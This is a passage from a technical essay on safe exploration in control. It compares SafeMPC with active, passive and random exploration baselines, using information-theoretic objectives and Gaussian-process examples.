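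Staying safe thus greatly reduced the information gathered in this experiment, but the reduction may be smaller for SafeMPC. The method tested here had no prior model of the dynamics and treated each control as a whole, so it could not correct a run that was going wrong. SafeMPC measures the state at every step and can abandon an outward move if it becomes doubtful that the system can return.

### Active, passive and random exploration

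Another missing comparison is with a controller that does not seek informative states. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive learning, in which an agent collects data while pursuing some other aim, from active learning, in which it seeks informative observations. The paper applies its planning problem, which has no safety constraints, to linear, nonlinear and multi-agent systems.

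Palafox and colleagues base their objective on directed information, a form of mutual information that accounts for the fact that an agent's later beliefs cannot affect its earlier observations. For each planned step, the objective therefore uses the entropy of the next observation given the earlier observations and inputs, minus the entropy that would remain if the agent's current belief about the dynamics were also given. They prove that the usual mutual information objective is a special case.

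For a GP, planning with mutual information means lowering the standard deviations along the plan as if each planned measurement had already taken place. This avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, and the last row of the table for the vehicle shows this approach. Because the agent does not know where its inputs will take it, the exact calculation has to average over possible future states and the beliefs that would follow from them. SafeMPC sums standard deviations instead, which takes less computation.

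A random baseline matters because, when resets are free, a static exploration method can look productive without being much better than random choice. Suppose there are ten locations with independent values, again with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Measuring each location once yields 23.1 nats of information. Choosing each of the ten measurements at random, which repeats some locations and misses others, yields an expected 16.1 nats, about 70% as much.

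Random inputs are usually a weaker baseline for a moving system. A vehicle that moves one cell left or right at random typically ends up only about 14 cells from its starting point after 200 steps, whereas a planned path could cover 200 cells. Random torques can soon carry a pendulum far from the upright position, however, because gravity amplifies small deviations.

A fair baseline for SafeMPC would choose a random torque at each step from those that still allow a safe return. It would have the same constraints and guarantee, so any difference in information would come only from the choice of measurements. Neither the SafeMPC papers nor Jagdt and colleagues report such a run.
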